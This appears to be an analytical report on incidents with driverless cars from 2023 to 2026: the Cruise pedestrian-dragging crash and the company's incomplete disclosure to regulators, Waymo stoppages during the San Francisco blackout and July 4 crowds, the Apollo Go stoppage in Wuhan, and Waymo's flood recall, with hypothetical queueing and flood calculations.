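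Pulling over after a minor collision gets a car out of traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car or against it. Cruise's software had no reliable way to check this. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote assistants, who were in Arizona. They connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still dragging the pedestrian. One assistant later recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the car's bonnet and hearing the bumps. Waiting for them would have blocked traffic for a few seconds. Koopman suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear the lane quickly because it had been criticised when they stopped and blocked streets. This is plausible, given the publicity those incidents received. In a later article, *Lessons from the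 Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he adds that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so this was the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect more narrowly, as a problem that could arise after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. Exponent likewise placed the woman face down on the road before the impact. Koopman, relying on the remote assistant's recollection, believes she was at least partly on the bonnet. If he is right, the defect may arise in a wider range of conditions than Cruise described.

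Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that the defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Under the Poisson formula, a fleet driving five million miles would have a 61% to 95% chance of having no such collision. Cruise's earlier record was therefore weak evidence about this hazard. Even so, the chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" afterward and cited the company's overall safety record as a reason to keep the fleet running.

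### What Cruise told regulators

At 3.45 am on 3 October, a Cruise manager reported on the company's internal messaging system that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators and city officials that day. Cruise staff planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer any questions, but not to raise the dragging themselves.

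Internet problems probably disrupted the video in three of the four meetings, including those with NHTSA and the DMV. Three people who attended the DMV meeting thought someone might have briefly mentioned a "minimal risk condition", but the DMV would not have learned from that phrase that the car had dragged a person. In the fourth meeting, officials from the city's transport, police and fire departments saw the video clearly and asked why the car had moved again.

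California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives a different account. It says that the footage the DMV saw ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned of the later movement from another government agency. The DMV received the complete video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel could not establish from computer records which video Cruise had shown, and its lawyers did not interview any regulators. They concluded that Cruise had probably tried to play the full version, and that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead. They also thought the dispute over the video mattered little, because Cruise should have explained the dragging in words.

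Cruise's written reports are easier to judge because they do not depend on anyone's memory of a meeting. The reports it sent NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash both left out the dragging. In November 2024, under an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. That admission weakens Quinn Emanuel's more favourable conclusion about the company's intentions.

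### Suspension, pause and recall

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. The suspension had no set end date, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services, soon also suspended Cruise's permit to carry the public, KQED reported.

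The reasons that the authorities and Cruise gave for the main measures can be separated as follows:

| Measure | Reasons related to driving | Reasons related to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| DMV suspends the commercial permit, 24 October 2023 | The cars were not safe for public operation | Cruise had misrepresented safety information |
| DMV suspends the driverless testing permit, 24 October 2023 | Test cars might also respond unsafely after hitting a pedestrian | Cruise's omission made it harder for the DMV to assess safety |
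| Cruise pauses all driverless operations nationwide, 26 October 2023 | Cruise had estimated how often a similar collision could recur | Cruise wanted to regain public trust |
| Cruise recalls 950 driving systems, 2 November 2023 | A car could pull over when it should stay still | Cruise hoped to improve public understanding of the crash |
| The Public Utilities Commission begins penalty proceedings, 1 December 2023 | None | Cruise had allegedly given incomplete information and made misleading public statements |

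In its testing order, the California DMV (2023) treated the October crash as evidence about Cruise's test cars too, although the car involved was operating under the commercial permit. Cruise gave the DMV's decision as one reason for its nationwide pause, so the disclosure failure contributed to the pause both directly and through the suspension.

It is less clear whether the car's performance or Cruise's incomplete disclosure contributed more to the suspension. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the result of a "self-inflicted wound", and Koopman thinks poor communication was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. But the DMV listed the cars' performance first in its order for the commercial permit, and Cruise's chief legal officer told a colleague that the DMV's main concern was the car's failure to distinguish a person underneath it from another object. The DMV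 presented the two failures as separate grounds. For reinstatement, Cruise had to show that it had tested its technical changes and explain why it had not initially shared complete data.

By 2 November, nine days after the suspension, Cruise had developed a software update that it said would have kept the car still. It had installed the update on cars with safety drivers and promised to install it on the rest before resuming driverless service. The update changed only the collision detection subsystem, so it did not address the car's failure to anticipate the first collision or its acceleration towards the crossing. NHTSA was already examining a wider problem with how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians. It had received two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and identified two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crossings.

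The suspension was also much broader than the defect, which concerned one manoeuvre after a collision. A rule requiring cars to stay still after hitting anything that might be a person, until a remote assistant had checked, would have addressed the defect directly, but not the DMV's difficulty in trusting Cruise's information. State rules adopted in 2026 give the DMV more scope to impose narrower restrictions.

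### The supervised return and the end of the service

Eleven employees involved in the briefings to regulators left the company, the chief executive resigned, and in December 2023 Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle the Public Utilities Commission's case, which carried a possible fine of $1.5 million, according to Fortune (2024). The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened investigations.

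Cruise restarted operations on 14 May 2024 with people in the cars to supervise the driving system, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). It had gone almost 14 months without driverless passenger service when General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, but did not give the crash as a reason.

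## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 and other mass stoppages

After the Cruise crash, regulators stopped a whole fleet because of what one car had done. Two years later, a power cut in the same city stopped many of Waymo's cars in one evening, although each car seems to have been working as designed. Fortune reported that a fire at a PG&E substation on Saturday 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Some blocked buses and emergency crews.

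### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Most of the known times come from two filings with California's Public Utilities Commission. In one, Waymo (2026) answered the Commission's questions about the blackout. The other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), draws on records of the city's emergency, fire and transport departments. PG&E's times for the start and peak of the outage appeared in Smart Cities Dive (2025).

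| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12.00 pm | Some traffic signals are already dark |
| 1.09 pm | The large outage begins |
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | The outage peaks, and Waymo starts sending cars back to its depot because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5 pm | Requests to Waymo's remote assistants rise well above the usual number |
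| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out and later gets stuck behind a disabled Waymo car |
| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives the most reports of stopped cars |
| Sunday | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

The pause did not clear the streets immediately. Waymo said in a blog post three days later, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that it had told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. Reports to the city peaked in the two hours after the pause, probably because cars already stuck stayed put and others still had to cross junctions without power on the way back. Tow truck operators said they were removing Waymo cars for hours, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

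Philip Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Waymo told city supervisors at a hearing in March 2026 that it waited because PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic, and because Waymo's usual procedure was to let passengers finish their trips, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately, and that the company complied. Nobody has published the time of that call, so it is unclear how far the pause was Waymo's own decision.

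The early warning signs were also mixed. A resident complained about a motionless Waymo car at a dark junction at about 2.30 pm, but the city had received six reports about driverless cars the previous Saturday, when nothing unusual was happening. Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals until about 5 pm. Even if that is right, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the pause.

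### How a precaution formed a queue

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn to cross. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits at the junction until someone answers. Waymo introduced this check early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and it had worked in smaller outages, but this time the requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them.

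The surge began at about sunset, so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the cars to judge. Waymo, however, attributed the surge to the scale of the outage and the cars' cautious programming.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and had 1,593 "stoppage events", the Commission's term for stops of at least two minutes from which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, a spokesperson said in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That article and a hearing summary from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, or SFCTA (2026), both put the number of stalled cars at more than 1,500. They mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, and the 829 in the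 affected area averaged about two stops each.

The count is a rough measure of the disruption. Waymo says the count includes stops caused by congestion and erratic human drivers, and that each stop would have to be reviewed to tell whether the car needed help. The count also treats a two-minute wait the same as a two-hour blockage. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

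A moderate rise in requests can overwhelm a team of remote assistants that normally copes. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 800 cars each meet a dark signal every four minutes, which makes 200 crossings a minute, and that 30 assistants each answer one request a minute.

| Crossings with a request | Requests per minute | Answers available per minute | Unanswered requests added per minute | Wait after 30 minutes |
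|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 30 | 0 | Negligible |
| 25% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 minutes |

At 25%, 600 requests are waiting after half an hour, and 30 assistants need 20 minutes to work through them. A backlog forms only above 15%, the level at which requests arrive as fast as the team can handle them. Smaller outages that stay below this level cause hardly any delay, so an operator could handle many of them without discovering that a large blackout would block its cars.

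This calculation overstates the wait in one respect. A car in the queue doesn't reach any more signals, so new requests become less frequent as the queue grows. Allowing for that, about 270 cars would be waiting after 30 minutes, and a car making a new request would wait about nine minutes for an answer. The queue would eventually level off at 320 cars. It could grow longer, though, because gridlock generates requests unrelated to traffic lights and some questions take more than a minute to answer. If the average answer took two minutes, the team could handle only 15 requests a minute and would fall behind even at 10%.

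The real traffic was lighter than in the example. If all 7,000 crossings had happened between the start of the large outage and the pause, they would have averaged about 24 a minute, and 30 assistants could have confirmed them all at the example's invented rate. Something else must have contributed: the crossings may have been concentrated in the early evening, the answers may have taken much longer than a minute, or other requests may have kept the assistants busy. Waymo's filing does not give the number of requests or the response times, which would help distinguish these explanations.

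The number of assistants working that evening is also unknown. Waymo's figure of about 70 dates from February 2026 and covers the whole fleet, of which San Francisco had roughly a third. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the supervisors that the company could add assistants when demand rose. His colleague Sam Cooper, who manages incident response, could not say how many extra staff Waymo had hired for such surges.

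### Did the mobile network fail too?

In the first days after the blackout, several outside engineers suspected that the power cut had disabled mobile phone masts, leaving the cars unable to reach their assistants. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, quoted a Waymo spokesperson who partly supported this theory, saying the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. Waymo's blog post and its filing to the Commission attribute the delays to the number of requests and do not mention connectivity.

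Both causes could have contributed. Nearly all the stopped cars later drove on by themselves, so a complete and lasting loss of contact is unlikely, but a slow or intermittent connection would have made each exchange longer and the queue worse. Waymo has not said how much of the delay came from the network.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Smith also considered whether the cars had rejected the advice they received or the company had managed its queue of requests poorly. He noticed in pictures that some taxis were blocking others. If assistants answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on the third car in a line when only the first can move. He suggested that some cars may have to be freed before others, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

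Koopman saw no sign of a software failure in the cars, based on the evidence available that weekend. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. This fits the company's later explanation. Smith's objection extends to the cars' design. He thinks a car arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it waits for assistance by pausing in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

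### Blocked emergency vehicles

The fire department's dispatch records list three cases in which Waymo cars interfered with its work. At the substation, firefighters had to move a car to make room for the units behind them. In the second case, a disabled car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call near 7th Street. Staff called Waymo's emergency hotline at 5.28 pm, then called again at 5.55 pm to ask when help would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late. The city did not report how the delay affected the patient.

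The third case was a fire in Chinatown. At 5.32 pm, the minute it dispatched the first crew, the city messaged driverless car companies to avoid the area, and it messaged them again five minutes later. A Waymo car nevertheless blocked Grant Avenue and held up an additional fire unit. A dispatcher called the hotline to have the car removed and was still on hold at 5.53 pm.

Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. These delays are harder to excuse than the cars' hesitation at junctions, since the hotline is meant to help in an emergency. According to SFMTA, dispatchers had also called the same hotline five times on 8 June 2025 without an effective response, and the problem persisted until the mayor texted Waymo.

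Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in remote assistance requests had also slowed its hotline. One possible reason is that its Event Response Team, which coordinates with emergency crews, is part of the remote assistance staff. If the same people handle hotline calls and remote assistance requests, a backlog of stopped cars makes it harder for the company to clear the most urgent ones.

The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one of the blocked transit vehicles was 41 minutes late. The total is probably an undercount, because city staff were too busy to record every case. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves, while the city's records mention at least four such incidents. But the city acknowledged that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from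 those of the blackout, which shut some underground stations and raised emergency calls by about 40%. Most of those calls were unrelated to driverless cars.

### What the regulators asked

The California DMV and the Public Utilities Commission both said they were looking into the incident (Roy, 2025, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*). At a conference with the Commission on 9 January, Waymo withheld its stoppage figures as trade secrets (Axios, 2026, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). It voluntarily disclosed the totals three weeks later but reserved the right to keep similar data confidential in future.

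San Francisco still had no access to data on where each stop happened and how long it lasted. The city wants this data to find out, for example, whether cars repeatedly get stuck near fire stations. It asked the Commission to require emergency plans that expand with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

In April the Commission decided to consider what further reporting and safety protocols driverless services should follow, according to CPUC (2026), a document in a separate union complaint. The union wants financial penalties and the suspension of Waymo's permit. The detailed public explanation of what caused the stoppages still comes from Waymo.

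A 2024 state law, AB 1777, requires operators to give emergency workers a phone line that reaches a human within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026. This requirement addresses the problem of the 53-minute call but does not shorten the queue of cars.

### A remedy that removes a precaution

Waymo's main change lets its staff mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there cross dark junctions with fewer requests for confirmation. Without this information, an unlit signal might mean that the light has failed or that the car's sensors are missing something. In a region known to have lost power, a failed light is much more likely.

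In the queue example, Waymo's change would work if it brought the share of crossings that prompt a request below 15%. The operator could also employ 50 assistants instead of 30, or reduce the fleet to 480 cars, which would generate exactly 30 requests a minute at the 25% rate. Waymo's change is cheaper than either and keeps the fleet running. Waymo has also introduced an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the example, an operator that acted after five minutes would face 100 unanswered requests instead of 600.

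A car that relies on regional outage information could cross a junction when an assistant would have told it to wait. It could misread the junction because a police officer is directing traffic by hand, some human drivers are not taking turns, or power has returned to one street before Waymo has updated its outage map.

How serious this is depends on how often the confirmations prevented a mistake, and Waymo has not released that figure. In another invented example, 1,000 of the 7,000 crossings involved a request, and the assistant stopped a dangerous move in one of every 500 requests. Without the checks, the fleet would make two dangerous moves during such a blackout but avoid hundreds of stops. If the assistants had merely approved what the cars already intended to do, dropping the checks would add no danger. Assistants can also be wrong, as in the school bus case that Senator Markey's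 staff described.

The old procedure also caused problems, some of them for people outside the cars, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance. There is therefore a reasonable case for fewer confirmations, especially when a car is moving slowly through a junction after a full stop. But only Waymo has the data needed to judge how strong that case is, and in its announcements it describes the benefit of crossing "more decisively" without estimating the added risk.

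Experts disagree about whether Waymo should have foreseen the problem. The company called the blackout a "novel challenge", but Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that it was not an edge case because "California loses power all the time". Both descriptions have some basis, since Waymo had prepared its cars for dark signals and had experience of smaller outages, but apparently had not prepared for hundreds of cars requesting confirmation at once. A simple calculation of the expected number of requests could have exposed this weakness without test driving.

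### The fireworks of July 2026

On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco again, this time without a blackout. More than 100,000 people had gathered on the waterfront to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4000 Cars on the Road*. When the crowd left, dozens of the cars stopped in the traffic in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Some drivers spent more than three hours stuck behind them.

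*Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that several cars stood for so long that their batteries ran out. A car with an empty battery can't respond to remote advice, so someone has to tow it through the same traffic jam. *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (SFist, 2026) reported that at one junction, other Waymo cars queued behind a disabled car instead of driving around it. The queue extended into the Presidio while human drivers gradually realised that the taxis were not moving and overtook them.

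Waymo attributed the disruption to "extreme traffic congestion". ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that many people in the area also lost mobile phone service. In the same report, Koopman explained that cars cannot get help without a connection, and that even with one, a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at once. Whether the cars themselves lost contact is unconfirmed.

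The December fix would have helped little here. Outage information helps cars at dark signals, and the new alert, as Waymo described it, responds to requests about them, but a traffic jam with working lights produces other kinds of requests. Although Waymo had corrected the specific cause of the earlier backlog, a large fleet could still need more help than Waymo's staff could provide.

The disruption was also easier to anticipate than the blackout, because the date and place of the fireworks were public. An operator could have excluded the Presidio for the evening or sent fewer cars there. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) describes a letter from Lurie to the state's transport secretary. Lurie wrote that Waymo's cars had struggled with the growing crowds and traffic even before the fireworks began. More than 30 became stuck in the only parking area for the show,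 and the gridlock trapped public shuttle buses. He asked the state to make companies prove they are ready for large crowds and changing traffic before they deploy their cars. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other major events, including the football World Cup.

At least two cars also drove over lit fireworks that night, one with passengers inside. The other was empty and caught fire, but nobody was hurt. This was a separate problem of recognising a road hazard. More remote assistants would have helped only if the cars had stopped and requested help.

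### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go driverless taxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8.57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by system failure, police say*, a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected.

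One passenger's car stopped after turning a corner. A screen displayed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff would arrive within five minutes, The Republic reported. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually opened the door and got out. Another passenger was stuck for nearly two hours, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). The article does not give the time when the last car left the road.

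Police and transport officials went to the scene with Apollo Go staff. In a statement early the next day, the police reported no injuries and attributed the event to a suspected system failure, without saying which system. The investigation was still open, and Baidu did not respond to a request for comment. Value the Markets' *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension* (2026), an article on an investment website, attributes the stoppage to a failed cloud connection and says that China stopped issuing new driverless permits on 29 April. The police statement does not confirm the cloud explanation, and the claim of a national halt needs a stronger source.

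### External shocks and internal faults

The San Francisco disruptions began with a change in the city that made driving harder for everyone. In Wuhan, the police account suggests a failure in the system that runs the cars, with no reported change in the roads or traffic.

| | San Francisco, December 2025 | Wuhan, March 2026 | San Francisco, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | City-wide power cut | Suspected system failure | Crowds and heavy traffic |
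| Known scale | 1,593 stops among 829 cars | At least 100 cars | Dozens of cars |
| Known duration | One ambulance delayed by 40 minutes | One passenger stuck for nearly two hours | Some drivers stuck for over three hours |
| Did outsiders have warning? | Yes, for several hours | None reported | Yes, the event was public |
| Official response | State inquiries and a city hearing | Police investigation | Mayor's request for state standards |

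The difference matters for choosing a restriction. An operator can watch outage maps and event calendars, then exclude an area or withdraw some of its cars beforehand. Such measures would not have prevented the Wuhan stoppage if the fault was in Baidu's own system, because the affected roads could have looked normal. For that kind of fault, the operator needs backup systems and cars that can pull over without central help. Installing software updates on a few cars at a time would also help if an update caused the fault.

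The power cut made the traffic lights fail, but the stoppage also depended on Waymo's decisions about how often its cars would ask for confirmation and how many people would be available to answer. Human drivers passed through the same junctions without a remote assistant, although they also got caught in the congestion. An operator that describes such an event only as a natural disaster or a utility failure leaves out the causes it can fix.

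A smaller fleet would limit the damage from either type of failure, but deciding how small is hard. About 100 stopped cars blocked roads in Wuhan, and a single stopped car in San Francisco delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

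## Flooded roads in San Antonio, Atlanta and San Francisco, 2026

In San Antonio, a Waymo car kept going when it should have stopped. Four months earlier, during the San Francisco blackout, the company's cars had stopped at junctions they could have crossed.

On 20 April 2026, San Antonio International Airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain, its third-wettest April day on record, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars after defect*. Forecasters issued two flash flood warnings for the area, both with a "considerable" threat level, and there was at least one swift-water rescue north-east of the airport. An empty Waymo taxi slowed but still drove into the water, and the current carried it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

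Waymo needed four days to get the car back. City park police let the company onto a trail beside the creek on Friday 24 April, and the recovery took most of the day, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall the same day.

Waymo cars had been stuck in floods before. About two weeks earlier, another empty car was stranded in high water at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive in San Antonio. Floods in Phoenix had also trapped Waymo cars with passengers inside. One of those floods came during a storm in September 2025, after which the company paused service there for three days. The recall chronology Waymo gave NHTSA starts on 20 April and includes none of these events. They may have happened on slower roads or for other reasons, but the omission makes it hard to tell how long Waymo had known about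 the problem.

### Detection worked, but the response was wrong

A car approaching water has to detect it, judge whether it can get through, and choose a response. In San Antonio the car detected the water and classified it as possibly impassable, but then chose the wrong response. Waymo described the defect similarly, reporting that on "higher speed roadways" its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross.

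Waymo estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the defect. The production dates run from March 2022 to the day of the flood, so some of the affected systems were four years old.

Waymo did not fill in the form's section on the cause of the defect. Engineers might have made the software less likely to stop on fast roads to avoid being hit from behind. That would explain why the defect did not extend to slower streets, but Waymo has not confirmed it.

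### Why slowing down does not help

Slowing is the right response to a shallow puddle, because tyres lose their grip more easily at speed. A flood adds two forces that do not depend on how fast the car is travelling. Water under the car lifts it, which reduces the weight on its tyres and therefore their grip. Moving water also pushes against its side. The car starts to slide when the push exceeds the remaining grip:

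½ρCAv² > μg(m − ρV)

On the left, ρ is the density of water, C is a drag coefficient, A is the underwater area of the car's side and v is the speed of the current. On the right, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, g is the acceleration due to gravity, m is the car's mass and V is the volume of water it displaces. Neither side includes the car's own speed.

The US National Weather Service warns that 12 inches of rushing water can carry away most cars, and two feet can carry away SUVs and pickup trucks. A rough calculation shows why the margin is so small. The example car weighs 2,200 kg, about as much as the electric Jaguars that Waymo used in San Antonio. Its watertight body is 4.5 metres long, has a floor area of 8 square metres and sits 17 cm above the road. The friction coefficient is 0.3 and the drag coefficient is 1.1.

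| Depth of water | Share of the car's weight still on its tyres | Current needed to push it sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 100% | The water does not reach the body |
| 12 inches | 51% | 7 mph |
| 16 inches | 14% | 3 mph |
| 18 inches | None | Any current, because the car floats |

A car with half its weight still on the road will float if the water rises just six more inches. The exact figures will differ for real cars, because water leaks in and adds weight, and the current also pushes on the wheels.

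Driving slowly through water can add to the danger. A car takes about 3.4 seconds to cross 30 metres of water at 20 mph and 6.7 seconds at 10 mph, so the current has twice as long to act on it. Slowing down before the water helps mainly by making it easier to stop in time, but the San Antonio car didn't stop.

### When should a car stop?

A car that stopped at every sign of water would be safe from floods but would often block the road for no reason. How cautious it should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that driving into impassable water is 200 times as bad as stopping needlessly, and let p be the chance that the water is impassable. Driving in then has an expected cost of 200p, and stopping has an expected cost of 1 − p. Stopping is better when:

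200p > 1 − p, or p > 1/201

On these invented figures, the car should stop whenever the chance exceeds about 0.5%. The San Antonio car had already classified the water as possibly impassable, which suggests the chance was well above that.

The same rule would cause many needless stops. If a fleet's cars came to 1,000 wet stretches of road during a storm, each with a 1% chance of being impassable, they would stop at all of them, and about 990 of those stops would be unnecessary. Many of the stopped cars might also request remote assistance at once, as they did in the blackout.

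Better information would reduce this conflict. If the car could detect that the water on 900 of the stretches was only an inch deep, it could drive through those and stop at the other 100.

### Why depth is hard to judge

A car's sensors mostly detect the surface of floodwater, but the danger depends on what is underneath. Muddy water hides the road from a camera, and calm water reflects the sky and nearby buildings. At night, calm water can look much like wet asphalt.

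Lidar has a related problem when its laser pulses hit smooth water at a shallow angle. Most of the light bounces away from the car, which leaves a gap in the data. Some pulses may bounce off the water, hit a wall and return along the same path, so the wall appears to be below the road. Heavy rain also scatters pulses before they reach the water.

The car can instead estimate the depth from its map, if the map records the height of the road. It finds the edge of the water, assumes that the water is level, and subtracts the road's height at its lowest point from its height at the edge. The car must locate the edge accurately. On a road with a 3% slope, an error of five metres changes the estimated depth by 15 cm, or six inches, which is the difference between 12 and 18 inches of water in the example above.

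The map may also be out of date, since a flood can wash away road that engineers measured months earlier. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) warned that shallow-looking water can hide washed-out pavement, stalled vehicles and fast-moving currents. In any of these cases, a car that subtracted the old road height from the water level would get a plausible but wrong answer.

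The speed of the current matters as much as the depth. Floating branches or ripples can reveal that speed, but smooth, fast water gives a camera little to track. Depth and current can both change within minutes, so a crossing that was safe for one car may not be safe for the next.

Human drivers face most of these difficulties too, but they may know that a particular underpass floods, or watch what happens to the vehicle in front. Developers can give an automated car similar information, but they have to decide in advance which evidence it should use and how heavily to weigh each kind.

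### An interim remedy based on weather and maps

Waymo's interim remedy of 20 April used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when flooding was likely, so that they would not have to judge the water's depth. A spokesperson told FOX Weather that the company was "limiting access to areas where flash flooding might occur" and was working on further software safeguards.

In a hypothetical rule that combines the two parts, an operator could mark every road that runs near a creek and has a speed limit of 40 mph or more. When forecasters issued a flash flood warning, the cars would treat the marked roads as closed until the warning ended. The operator would lose little service in dry weather and wouldn't need new driving software.

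This kind of restriction depends on someone knowing which roads flood and on the warning arriving before the water. If, for example, water covers an underpass ten minutes before forecasters issue a warning, and the operator takes another five minutes to close the road to its cars, any car that arrives in those 15 minutes has only its own software to rely on. As Waymo described it, the interim remedy did not change how that software responded to water.

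Waymo had driven in San Antonio for only about two months, so it had little experience of which roads there flooded. It kept its passenger service in the city closed, and Government Technology reported that the pause appeared to be the company's longest yet. Trained specialists continued to test the cars on the city's roads.

A Waymo spokesperson told Local News Matters (2026) that the recall had not disrupted service in the San Francisco Bay Area. This is unsurprising, because the recall's controls take effect only in bad weather and the region gets little rain between May and October. Its first heavy storms of the season came in November.

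### The Atlanta flood

The next failure came in Atlanta on 20 May, two weeks after Waymo submitted its recall report. More than two inches of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour. One Waymo car stalled on North Avenue in water nearly up to its headlights. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that this was the only car that had to be recovered and "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid".

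Rachael Knudsen, a journalist at the newspaper, was a passenger in one of the other cars. In an interview quoted by The Washington Times (2026), she said the car got past one pool of water but did not slow down as much as she expected as it approached a second. She did not think the second pool was especially deep. AccuWeather reported that the car drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded.

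The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning for the storm, but it may have come too late. In Recently Heard's *Atlanta Waymos Stuck In Road Flooding Prompt Pause In Operations*, a badly garbled copy of the newspaper's report, Waymo appears to say that flooding began before forecasters issued any advisory. If so, weather controls triggered only by an official alert could not have kept the cars away. The operator would have needed its own rainfall measurements, or a rule that closed roads as soon as one car reported water.

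### Did the recall cover the Atlanta street?

The recall applies only to "higher speed roadways", a term Waymo did not define. The San Antonio road had a 40 mph limit, so roads with that limit or a higher one clearly qualify, but slower streets may or may not. Whether the Atlanta stranding was a recurrence of the recalled defect therefore depends partly on a speed threshold that Waymo has not published.

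If the description of the defect covered North Avenue, the interim remedy failed within a month, because it was supposed to keep cars off such roads when they were likely to flood. If the description did not cover North Avenue, the remedy may have worked as intended, but Waymo had defined the defect too narrowly to prevent a similar accident.

The cause may also have been different from the one in San Antonio, where the car detected that the water might be impassable and drove on anyway. Knudsen described a car that barely slowed, which could mean that it misjudged the depth or did not identify the water as a hazard. A software change that made cars stop at possibly impassable water would fix the San Antonio failure but would not help a car that misjudged the water as shallow.

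NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the letter acknowledging the recall, describes the hazard as "standing water", but the San Antonio car had entered a current strong enough to carry it away. Waymo's phrase, "potentially untraversable flooded lane", covers both still and moving water. Engineers who tested only in still water could miss the force of a current.

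### Pauses in six cities

Waymo suspended service in Atlanta first. On Friday 22 May it announced pauses in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because severe weather was forecast, according to The Washington Times. AccuWeather also lists Nashville, which brings the total to six cities, the same number as in Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Service had resumed in some of the cities by the time AccuWeather published its article, and in Atlanta by the end of May.

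Waymo paused service in Atlanta after cars were already stuck. The Texas pauses were precautionary, so they did not depend on any car recognising a flood or choosing the right response, but they also stopped trips on roads that would probably have stayed dry. A citywide pause makes sense when the operator cannot tell which streets will flood or doubts that its cars will respond correctly, and after Atlanta, Waymo had reason to worry about both.

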